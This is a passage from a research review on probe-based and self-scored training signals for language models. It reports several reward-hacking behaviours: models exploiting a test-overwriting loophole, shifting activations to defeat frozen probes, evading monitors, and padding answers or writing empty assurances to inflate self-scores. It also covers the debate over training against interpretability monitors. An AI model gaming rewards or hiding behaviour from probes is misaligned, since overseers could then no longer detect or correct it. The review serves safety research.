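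Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, tested how well old gradients select training data. They saved the gradients of 10,000 candidate examples at step 80 of a training run, used them to choose 1,000 examples at step 120, and compared these with the examples chosen using new gradients. The rankings from old and new gradients had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.99, but the old gradients missed between 10% and 22% of the examples that the new ones selected, because small changes in score matter most near the cutoff. When the gradients were 240 steps old instead of 40, they missed 31%. A high correlation between old and new rankings is therefore weak evidence that a filter still removes the same data.

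Recomputing every score took 66 minutes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues reduced this to 18 minutes by recomputing only the 30% of candidates with the highest old scores, which recovered the same top 1,000 in all seven settings they tried at this distance. They check for problems by comparing old and new scores on the recomputed examples. As with selective labels, this check covers only the selected examples, so it cannot detect a low-ranked example whose score has risen sharply.

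They also trained models on the selected data, this time with quotas for each data source and prompt length. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 55.3% with full recomputation, 51.0% with partial recomputation and 38.9% with random selection. The gap between full and partial recomputation was about as large as the variation between repeated training runs on identical data, but partial recomputation did worse in every repeated comparison. Without the quotas, accuracy was only 26.3% even with full recomputation, lower than with random selection, because all the chosen examples came from one source.

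In this experiment, the gradients came from a run on randomly chosen data, so the selections never affected the features used to make them. The 10% to 22% is the effect of ordinary drift, and training the model on the selected data could give better or worse results.

Reddy and colleagues found a much larger change when the training was itself harmful. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradients of such harmful answers. In the original Mistral model, the score had an AUC of 0.431 for picking out the insecure code, slightly worse than guessing. In the fine-tuned model, the AUC was 0.865. For Qwen, it rose only from 0.552 to 0.604.

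With Mistral, a developer who scored the data only once, before training, would have missed the connection. Scoring the data again would have revealed it, but only after the model had learned from the insecure code. The harmful answers used for comparison also came from fine-tuned models, so a developer would not have had them before training.

Studies of selection during training do not settle whether re-scoring is worthwhile. In *DataFlex* (2026), repeated selection with LESS raised Mistral-7B's accuracy to 45.2%, compared with 39.4% for a fixed baseline and 39.3% for random selection. On a smaller Llama model, random selection during training reached 43.1%, about as good as the scored methods and far above the baseline's 31.9%, so the scores added little there. The one-off methods in the comparison calculate their scores differently, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. *Holdout-Loss-Based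 Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that periodic updates can add as little as about 1.5% to running time, though its scores come from the model's prediction errors instead of its internal features.

### Choosing which answers people compare

Features can also determine which pairs of answers a developer pays people to compare. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) repeats this selection as the model trains. In each round, the current model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The algorithm selects 50 pairs for labelling, trains the model on them with DPO, and starts the next round with the updated model.

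DPO treats the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), multiplied by β, as the model's own estimate of an answer's reward. For each pair, Lin and colleagues calculate g, the difference between the gradients of the two estimates, and score the pair by

√(gᵀV⁻¹g)

where V is a matrix that accumulates ggᵀ over the pairs already chosen. The score is high when a pair differs from those pairs. For example, let V start as the identity matrix and suppose the first chosen pair has g = (1, 0). Another pair with the same g then drops from 1 to 0.71, while one with g = (0, 1) keeps its score of 1.

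Every round requires new gradients for all the candidates and for the pairs chosen earlier. With the same number of labels, the method produced answers with higher average rewards than random selection or two older methods did. A reward model both supplied the labels and graded the final answers, so the result does not show that people would prefer them. Lin and colleagues found that the best data depend on the model. Of three preference datasets, the one that worked best for one version of Gemma worked worst for another. They did not compare recomputed gradients with gradients from the starting model, so the benefit of updating the features is unknown.

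*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) avoids feature drift by taking its features from a frozen model. Small networks on top of that model predict the quality of answers from 30 other models and the uncertainty of each prediction, and are retrained after every batch of labels. The system then sends pairs with a large predicted difference in quality for labeling. DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs than with 60,000 random ones, but training a reward model took about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset. Three older selection methods, which chose uncertain pairs or the best answers, did worse than random selection under DPO. Always preferring a large Qwen model's answer to a small one's, which requires no labels, did slightly better than the new methods under DPO but far worse for reward models.

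Random selection is also a strong competitor when the answers come from the model in training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that recalculates its scores from the current policy's output probabilities. The method chooses the prompts with the most varied answers, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in estimated reward. Across several models with up to 7 billion parameters, it had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The exception was Gemma-2B when trained to be harmless. Its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed with selected pairs, but with random pairs they fell by an average of 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed.

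## Experiments in which probe scores are the training signal

A developer who uses a probe only to route or filter answers still relies on something else to judge them, such as a reviewer or a separate training objective. A more direct method is to train on the probe's score itself, as a reward or a loss. Two studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that a fixed probe soon became worthless as a training target. But Prasad and colleagues trained a model for 360 steps on the scores of fixed probes, and the probes still worked afterwards.

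### A loss on the model's own activations

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers wanted to know whether a probe could make a model safer without demonstrations of refusal. They therefore chose two models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer tended to refuse, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation. To train for honesty, they used the unmodified reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

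The harmfulness probes learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers in a public dataset. Training then ran for 50 steps. At each step, the current model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, the probe scored every token of the answers, and the update reduced

probe loss + β × KL(original model ‖ current model)

The probe loss averages max(0, 1 + score) over the tokens. The KL term compares the two models only on a fixed set of ordinary instructions and answers, unlike the usual penalty in reinforcement learning. It protects general ability without penalizing changes in how the model responds to harmful requests.

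Gradients pass through the probe into the model, so this training uses the scoring term of the two-part gradient and omits the text term. The loss does not directly make any answer less likely, so behaviour changes only if the altered activations lead the model to write something different.

The researchers compared single probes with sets of 16 probes at the same layer, where a token counted as harmful if any of the 16 flagged it. They also compared linear probes with non-linear ones. They tested each type of probe frozen, updated from its current weights after every step, and retrained from scratch after every step.

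### Why the frozen probes failed

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates how much real help a harmful answer gives from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of frozen probe.

In Llama, the activations for harmful and harmless answers both shifted during the first few steps in the direction that lowers the probe's score. The two groups remained separable, but the harmful group crossed the probe's fixed boundary, and eventually the probe flagged nothing.

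Suppose harmful tokens score 2 and harmless ones −2. The loss is 3 for each harmful token and 0 for each harmless one. If an update lowers every score by 3, the scores become −1 and −5 and the loss falls to zero, even though the model writes the same text.

Refitting the probe on the current model's activations cancels this gain, and would cancel the gain from another shift too. In the example, the new boundary would lie midway between the shifted groups, and the scores would return to 2 and −2. The model's own answers can keep a low score only if their activations become more like those of the harmless texts, and one way to do that is to write something harmless.

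Adjusting the threshold alone would not have kept up, because the refitted probes' weights also rotated by up to about 90° over the run.

### What refitting achieved

Both kinds of refitting substantially reduced harmful compliance, while the models kept at least 95% of their average score on three tests of general ability. Restarting the probe from scratch worked about as well as continuing from its current weights. On Llama, training with a set of non-linear probes made the model less harmful than training with a single linear probe at the same level of ability, even though the two had detected harmful answers about equally well before training. So a probe's initial accuracy doesn't fully predict how well it will work as a training target.

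On Mistral, the researchers also compared DPO with training against refitted probes, using the same pairs of harmful and harmless answers. Training against the probes gave a better balance of safety and ability when data were scarce, but the two methods were comparable with 5,000 pairs.

Qwen's honesty also improved on the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it said it believed when asked plainly. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. These figures come from only 100 prompts, and the researchers selected checkpoints by their MASK scores, so the real gains may be somewhat smaller. The difference between 0.70 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance.

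### Safe answers that were also useless

The retrained Llama and Mistral models explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but had no usable content, such as a program that called nonexistent functions. A large share of responses, particularly from Mistral, were broken text, such as one sentence repeated over and over or a count upwards where a list should have been filled in.

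The loss permits all of this because it specifies only what to avoid. Nonsense or a recipe can satisfy it as well as a polite refusal can. StrongREJECT also gives nonsense a low score, because nonsense helps nobody do harm. The KL term and the ability tests cover ordinary requests, so neither would reveal that the model becomes incoherent on harmful ones.

Qwen's answers stayed coherent. When a prompt demanded an article proving that the *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while the trained model said that the animal was real. Qwen already answered correctly without pressure, so training had an honest behaviour to build on, whereas Llama had lost its habit of refusing. That may explain the difference, but the honesty loss also covered 16 layers instead of one. MASK checks only whether an answer contradicts the model's belief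 about the central claim, so it misses other falsehoods, such as the trained model's statement in the same article that museum staff had first labelled the skeleton *Diplodocus*.

### Whether new probes could still read the property

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to each model and tested them on 250 labelled texts of each kind. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

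| Training | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Single linear probe, frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
| Single linear probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Single linear probe, retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
| Set of non-linear probes, frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 | – |
| Set of non-linear probes, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Set of non-linear probes, retrained | 0.84 | 0.86 | – |

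The frozen rows are the most surprising. Training had made the original probe useless, but a new probe worked about as well as one on the untrained model, so the model still contained the information but represented it differently.

These tests used texts from a dataset, but training put direct pressure only on the activations of the model's own answers. The models still distinguished harmful texts from harmless ones, which monitoring requires, but a new probe might do worse on the harmful answers that a trained model still writes. When the researchers retrained the probes from scratch during training, harmfulness also became harder to detect in some later layers. On MASK, where Qwen's behaviour improved, probes were weak from the start, with an AUC of 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after.

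### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to catch claims it had invented in long factual answers. One probe locates each factual claim and another estimates whether it is invented. If the second probe flags a claim, the model reviews it in a separate context and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two further probes supply the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. The researchers trained all four probes on labels from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web when judging facts.

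The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original model, one for whether the text is legible and one for whether it is on topic. If a garbled correction scored 0.9 on the probe but 0.1 for legibility, its reward would be at most 0.09. The Zurich and Tübingen loss had no such safeguard. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every correction.

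The full system reduced invented claims by 58%. For each flagged claim, it generated 32 candidate corrections and used the probes to choose the best. About 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the trained model inventing less in its ordinary answers. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made later errors less likely. The remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

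Much of the benefit did not require training. The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. In Goodfire's account of the work, Prasad and colleagues report that inserted corrections contributed 24.9 points without training.

The 10-point improvement is the clearest evidence of a change in the policy. It is a side effect, because training rewarded the model for handling flagged claims well, not for its original answers. The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the evaluation could repeat errors in the labels, though the researchers also checked samples by hand.

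### What the transfer test measured

During training, the reward probes ran on the frozen copy of the original model. After training, the researchers used the same probes to choose the best of 32 candidate corrections, running them on either the original model's activations or the trained model's. The model successfully corrected or retracted essentially the same share of claims in both cases. A developer could therefore discard the copy after training and run the probes on the trained model.

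The transfer test, from a single training run, depends only on how the probes rank the candidates. If training had lowered every score by the same amount, the same candidate would still have won. Something close to this happened to the frozen probes in Zurich and Tübingen, so the test could not have detected that failure.

The test was harder for the two monitoring probes because they ran on the trained model's activations with a fixed threshold. With inserted corrections, 85% of the claims they flagged were invented, and they caught 56% of all invented claims. Unlike the earlier validation, the test also used automatically located claims, so these figures do not isolate the effect of feature drift.

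In the Goodfire account, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. But the probe scores came from a frozen copy of the model, so training did not reward changes to the model's representations, and the experiment did not compare the two. It supports only the narrower conclusion that 360 steps of training did not change the features enough to disrupt the rankings. This is consistent with the small drift other researchers measured during ordinary reinforcement learning.

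### A fixed probe without gradients

The two main studies differ in both whether the features moved and whether gradients passed through the probe. *Steering RL Training* (2025), by Aria Wong and several collaborators, comes closer to separating these factors. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. If the model's code defined its own testing function, that function replaced the real tests. After 200 steps of GRPO, the model exploited the loophole in 79% of its answers.

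Wong and collaborators fitted a linear probe for these exploits on the original model's activations and kept it fixed. When the probe flagged an answer, they subtracted as much reward as a correct solution earns, but they did not pass gradients through the probe. They suggest running the probe during generation to save time, which implies that it read the current policy's activations. In three runs, the trained models' exploit rate was 0%, and each run produced at most three exploits among about 51,000 training answers.

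The probe was 80% accurate during these runs, yet it reduced exploits more than a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate. The average exploit rate with the simulated monitor was 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of exploitation. A simpler explanation is that there were almost no exploits to catch, so most of the probe's errors were false alarms. It must have flagged about 20% of the honest answers, four times the rate the researchers had set its threshold to allow. It may still have caught nearly every exploit, whereas the simulated monitor was designed to miss 10%.

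Missing 10% of exploits is enough for training to favour them on problems the model can't solve. An answer that passes the tests earns 3.5, including 0.5 for correct formatting, and a detected exploit loses 3. An exploit therefore earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, while an honest failure earns 0.5. A penalty of 4 would lower the exploit's average to −0.1 but would also penalise wrongly flagged answers more heavily.

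The same probe was less reliable when the researchers used it to discard flagged answers instead of penalising them. In one of three runs, its accuracy fell, it discarded more than half of the answers, and the exploits it missed came to dominate the answers that remained. The missed exploits contained more comments and more misleading descriptions of the code than the ones it caught. This looks like selection for exploits that the probe misses, though one run is not enough to establish that.

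*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports training Qwen3-4B with a loophole that let it overwrite tests, but here the models learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in probes and in language-model judges. Monitors that passed more information into training suppressed exploits better but also led to more evasion. Monitors redesigned based on these findings cut the exploit rate from 70–100% to zero in two other settings, one involving flattery and the other invented biographical facts.

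In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) also used a fixed detector without passing gradients through it. The detector uses the strength of signals from selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, to estimate whether an answer is false. The researchers trained a system that answers questions from supplied documents, and subtracted this estimate from its reward. Depending on the model, the system gave answers with unsupported claims 3 to 11 percentage points less often than the best competing system. Jia and colleagues argue that freezing the base model keeps the detector's features stable. That holds only if they switch off the trained adapters when computing the features, because adapters change activations even when the base weights are frozen.

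### A penalty compared with preference labels

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes to train Gemma-3-1B in two ways. The first used probe scores to build preference pairs for DPO. The original model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the reply scored least toxic became the preferred one and the reply scored most toxic the rejected one. The second trained the model on toxic comments with a loss that penalised high probe scores on its current activations, and gradients passed through a frozen probe.

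The last two columns below are for probes that were not used to train the model. The held-out probes were fitted to the original model's activations on separate data, while the new probes were fitted to the trained model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
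| DPO, pairs from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies to about 22% of the test comments. DPO clearly reduced this rate, while the penalty hardly affected the rise caused by training on toxic text, since the difference between 38% and 35% is only three replies out of 100. Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowered the probe's scores for both toxic and harmless text, which would match the shift in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments.

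Probe accuracy fell most when no probe had influenced the training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probe labels encourages a model to preserve the features behind those labels. The text classifier may instead have removed the most obvious toxicity and left borderline replies, which are harder for any probe to classify. The study ran each condition only once and got noisy results, which are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

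### Reconciling the two main results

Both main studies used fixed probes, but only Prasad and colleagues also fixed the features. The table adds the related experiments.

| Experiment | Features | Gradient through the probe | Probe refitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich and Tübingen, frozen | Current model | Yes | No | Harmful compliance continued |
| Zurich and Tübingen, updated | Current model | Yes | Yes | Harmful compliance fell, often through evasive or broken answers |
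| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | Current model | Yes | No | Toxicity barely changed |
| *Steering RL Training*, penalty | Current model, apparently | No | No | Almost no exploits |
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy | No | No | Fewer invented claims |

When gradients pass through a fixed probe, training can lower the probe's score by shifting the model's activations, as it did in Llama within a few steps. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead, the same shift would earn no reward, so the model has to write something that scores better. The results therefore do not conflict. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the gradient matters more than the changing features, because a fixed probe apparently kept working for 200 steps on the activations of the model being trained when no gradient passed through it.

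That comparison still spans different models and tasks. Prasad and colleagues trained a standard chat model to reconsider its claims, while the Zurich and Tübingen researchers tried to restore caution to models that lacked it. Prasad and colleagues used attention-based probes trained on Gemma's own answers, whereas the other team's harmfulness probes were trained on an existing dataset. Prasad and colleagues also used the legibility and relevance ratings, which could have blocked some misleading answers.

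To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train the same model on the same task with the same probe in three separate runs, using a live loss, a live reward without gradients, and a reward from a frozen copy. Adding the text ratings to only some of the runs would show how much they contribute. People would also have to judge the answers independently, because a falling probe score could mean success or failure.

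### The dispute over training on internals

Some AI safety researchers think that developers should never train on the output of interpretability tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts pushes a model partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes (2026) quotes this argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs, never on what interpretability tools show about how it produced them, because developers use those tools to find out that the model is misbehaving.

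The frozen-probe runs are a clear case of what Yudkowsky described, since the detector's score improved but the behaviour did not. The refitted runs show that the balance between the two effects can differ greatly. Mowshowitz also predicted that developers who break the rule will quickly lose their ability to see what a model is doing. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, this happened with the original probe but not with new ones, at least after 50 steps on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Results from so little training cannot rule out the danger, and Wehner and Fritz note that models trained specifically to defeat activation monitors have done so.

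Byrnes agrees that the straightforward method is almost certainly a bad idea for language models but sees an exception in the human brain. People feel distress when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so beliefs can trigger reward. In Byrnes's simplified picture, beliefs and desires are held in separate systems. Prediction errors update the beliefs and reward updates the desires, so reward cannot directly distort the beliefs that trigger it.

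A frozen copy partly achieves this separation because reward cannot change the features that the probe reads. But unlike a person's beliefs, those features are never updated with new information. Byrnes later added a correction that applies in both cases: reward will still favour any deception that happens not to trigger the alarm. Cundy and Gleave observed this selection with GRPO.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) is more optimistic about reinforcement learning for the same reason. It argues that reward selects among things a model already does, so with an accurate probe most unflagged answers will be good. If 16 of 32 answers are exploits and the probe catches 15, only one of the 17 unflagged answers is an exploit. Training on gradients through the probe, by contrast, can make the small changes in activations that hide a behaviour. The frozen-probe results fit this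 account. But if the one missed exploit gets a higher reward than the honest answers, training will produce more like it, and the first batch will be a poor guide to the whole run. The essay also ranks gradients through a probe as the worst option without considering that refitting the probe can change the outcome.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on these methods but does not yet recommend them for the most advanced models. Nanda points out that all training puts pressure on an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to treat internals differently. Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons rather than because someone is watching, may also be easier to specify internally. Training usually takes the easiest route, so a probe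 only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn.

Nanda worries most that regular refitting might produce models that no probe can read easily, and expects that developers who use a fixed probe will still be able to train another one later. The Zurich and Tübingen results support this expectation about fixed probes and show little sign of the feared damage from refitting. On the main test, new probes lost at most 0.04 AUC in any of the three arrangements, although the loss reached 0.06 on another set of texts for Mistral after training against updated non-linear probes. But Nanda's concern is about the eventual effect of repeated pressure. Longer runs are worth testing because some later layers became less readable, and this happened only with probes retrained from scratch.

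### Keeping a probe out of training

Other critics are more concerned with having an independent check than with whether a particular probe survives. A commenter on Nanda's essay argued that if a developer trains on internal signals and no longer sees the bad behaviour, the model may have hidden it, and the developer needs a detector that was not used in training to find out. The commenter also feared that companies would adopt a useful method unless someone had already proved it harmful. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, which may not all fail together, and that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be a dependable final test. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) applied the critics' concern to Goodfire's plans and asked whether the company was managing the risk properly.

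Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes were a small version of such a check. Each probe was trained on a different set of 500 examples, and the average cosine similarity between two probes' weights was only 0.25. If training shifts the activations by 4 units directly against one probe, another probe's score changes by about 1 unit, assuming weight vectors of length 1, so the second probe is harder to disable by accident. But under the penalty, the held-out probes lost slightly less accuracy than the training probe in one condition and about the same in the other, so the practical benefit was small. A probe that reads the same layer and is trained on similar texts may also share the first probe's mistakes.

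A stronger check would use held-out probes of different types, trained on different data and layers, and test them on answers from the trained model that careful reviewers had confirmed were bad. The developer would also have to avoid choosing checkpoints by the held-out score, since that would favor models that score well on the held-out probes, which holding them out was meant to prevent. A newly fitted probe could not replace this check because it would not show whether an existing probe still works.

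*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers could train on interpretability tools at the very end, with no further training of the model's abilities. They would have to run safety evaluations on the version from before that stage and release it alongside the new one. This protects the evaluation from the final stage of training but leaves open whether that stage made the new version better or only harder to interpret.

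A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a way to compare training against a detector with holding it out for testing. Suppose a company trains models without using the detector, discards any that it catches, and tries again until one passes. If each attempt has a 60% chance of producing a good model, a 30% chance of a bad one that the detector catches and a 10% chance of a bad one that it misses, the model that passes is bad with probability 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. Training against the detector is safer only if it produces bad but undetected models less often than that. The essay's author objected that a single model can behave well in some situations and badly in others, so the calculation is at best a rough guide. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a company that corrects its training after every failure is using the held-out detector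 to shape the next model.

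## Experiments in which the model scores its own answers

A self-score comes from the model's own probabilities or judgements. Unlike the probes in the previous section, it has no separate weights that a developer could freeze, refit or hold back for testing. Researchers have used two kinds of self-score as rewards: the model's confidence in its answer, and its judgement of whether the answer is correct.

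### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that trains a model to reason without showing it any true answers. The only reward is self-certainty, a measure of confidence that some of the same researchers had earlier used to pick the best of several answers. At each position in an answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, and averages the result over the answer:

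self-certainty = average over positions of −(1/V) Σ log(V·pⱼ)

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j. The quantity being averaged is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's own. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, it takes these values:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty at that position |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
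| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 3.57 |

A two-token answer with the probabilities in the second and third rows would score 1.25. The model scores higher in the last row, where it splits its probability mainly between two tokens, than when it puts 97% on one. The formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mainly rewards a model for assigning very low probabilities to unlikely tokens. The score has no upper limit because it keeps growing as those probabilities approach zero.

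Intuitor uses this score, self-certainty, in GRPO. The policy writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes the more certain ones more likely. The score only weights each answer, which corresponds to the text term of the gradient. When Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty directly as a loss, which lets training raise the score without changing the answer, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

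The usual version worked well in short runs. Training on 7,500 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a standard test from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with true answers. Its accuracy on a programming test rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO with true answers on the same mathematics problems left it at 8.5%.

### A frozen scorer and a changing one

Zhao and colleagues also compared two sources for the score, a frozen copy of the base model and the current policy. Near step 100, the policy trained on the frozen copy's scores learned to inflate them by adding an already solved problem after its answer, which raised the average certainty. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The run scored by the current policy stayed stable.

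A frozen copy was the safer choice in the previous section because the danger there was a change in the features. Here the policy learned to produce text that the scorer overrated. Intuitor had no relevance rating like the one Prasad and colleagues used, which would probably have penalised an unrelated extra problem.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the changing scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but don't establish how. One possibility is that an easy extra problem raises the average by less as training makes the policy more certain of its ordinary reasoning.

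Zhao and colleagues' appendix suggests that a changing scorer gives only limited protection. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 already tended to answer the question and then start on an unrelated one. Training with the changing scorer made this worse, so a changing scorer can reinforce much the same habit that the other policy learned from the frozen one. They solved the problem with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per question.

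### What happens in longer runs

Intuitor's main mathematics runs lasted 58 steps for the smaller models and 117 for the larger ones, too short to show whether the stability lasts. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for longer with five rewards that need no reference answers. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Self-certainty was among the slowest to deteriorate and did not collapse within one pass through the data. A reward for the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low entropy, another measure of confidence, led to repetition.

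He and colleagues also varied the batch size, the KL penalty, the sampling temperature and the number of answers per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With the most stable combination they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Intuitor itself in this way in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. Accuracy rose early and later declined in all three models. For Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they report runs in which self-certainty kept rising while validation accuracy fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same Llama model improve steadily over a short run.

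Lu and colleagues then tested which part of the signal was misleading. They ranked the tokens in each answer by certainty and rewarded the average certainty of one band at a time. Rewarding the most certain tenth produced quick gains, then a large decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement, and accuracy ended at about 60%. This suggests that the model can raise its average by becoming extremely certain of a few tokens without improving the weak steps.

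The paper's own method compares answers to the same question across several bands, and rewards an answer only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on 12 tests was 39.2% at the end of training, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor's best checkpoint. With the other two models, the final checkpoint scored 0.7 and 1.3 points below the best one, so the method may delay the decline without preventing it.

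*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that training on internal signals works better for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and attributes this to the greater variety in base models' output. Training a model to be more certain helps less if it already answers almost the same way every time.

### How training strengthens a first preference

He and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a theorem about majority voting. The policy answers a question many times, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the most common one. Let p be the probability of the most common answer and β the strength of the KL penalty. If training fully optimised this reward, p would become

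p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1 and the model answers "12" 40% of the time, more often than anything else. One round raises this to 64%, a second to 83% and a third to 93%. Real updates raise it by less. If "12" remains the most common answer and every update makes it more common, the policy eventually gives only that answer. This happens whether or not "12" is correct, so the process can converge on a bad result, as can repeated retraining in the theory section.

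The calculation measures the KL penalty from the latest policy in each round. A penalty measured from the original model would stop the process at 64% in this example. This penalty would limit the sharpening, but it could not correct a wrong majority answer.

He et al. trained the model separately on 25 problems, with 100 passes per problem and an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

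The early gains can still be real. In another test, they trained the model on six problems for which the highest reward mostly went to a wrong answer. The model still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong, because its confidence was a better guide to correctness on those. Accuracy can therefore rise as long as confidence and correctness agree on most problems, even while training entrenches errors on the rest.

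### Asking the model whether it is right

A model's rating of its finished answer can differ from its confidence while writing it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses such ratings in a method called RLME. After the model solves a problem, an evaluator is given the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to "Yes". In the live version, the current policy is also the evaluator.

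With live self-evaluation, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from about 30% to more than 90% accuracy on school mathematics problems, almost exactly the same result as training with true answers. A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the live evaluator. Rentschler and Roberts take this as a sign that training had little effect on how well the model evaluates answers.

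When training continued well past the point where accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the answer many times, and both made the evaluator more likely to output "Yes". Stopping early would have avoided the drop in accuracy, but a developer would have needed the correct answers to know when to stop, because the reward did not reflect the drop.

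Rentschler and Roberts averaged the judgements of the live model and three frozen models from other developers. This made the reward smoother but did not prevent the same collapse, because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. The four models evidently shared some weaknesses despite being trained independently.

### The effect of a few true answers

Showing the evaluator the true answer to some of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended run with true answers on 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly with 1%, which is about one of the 96 prompts in each update.

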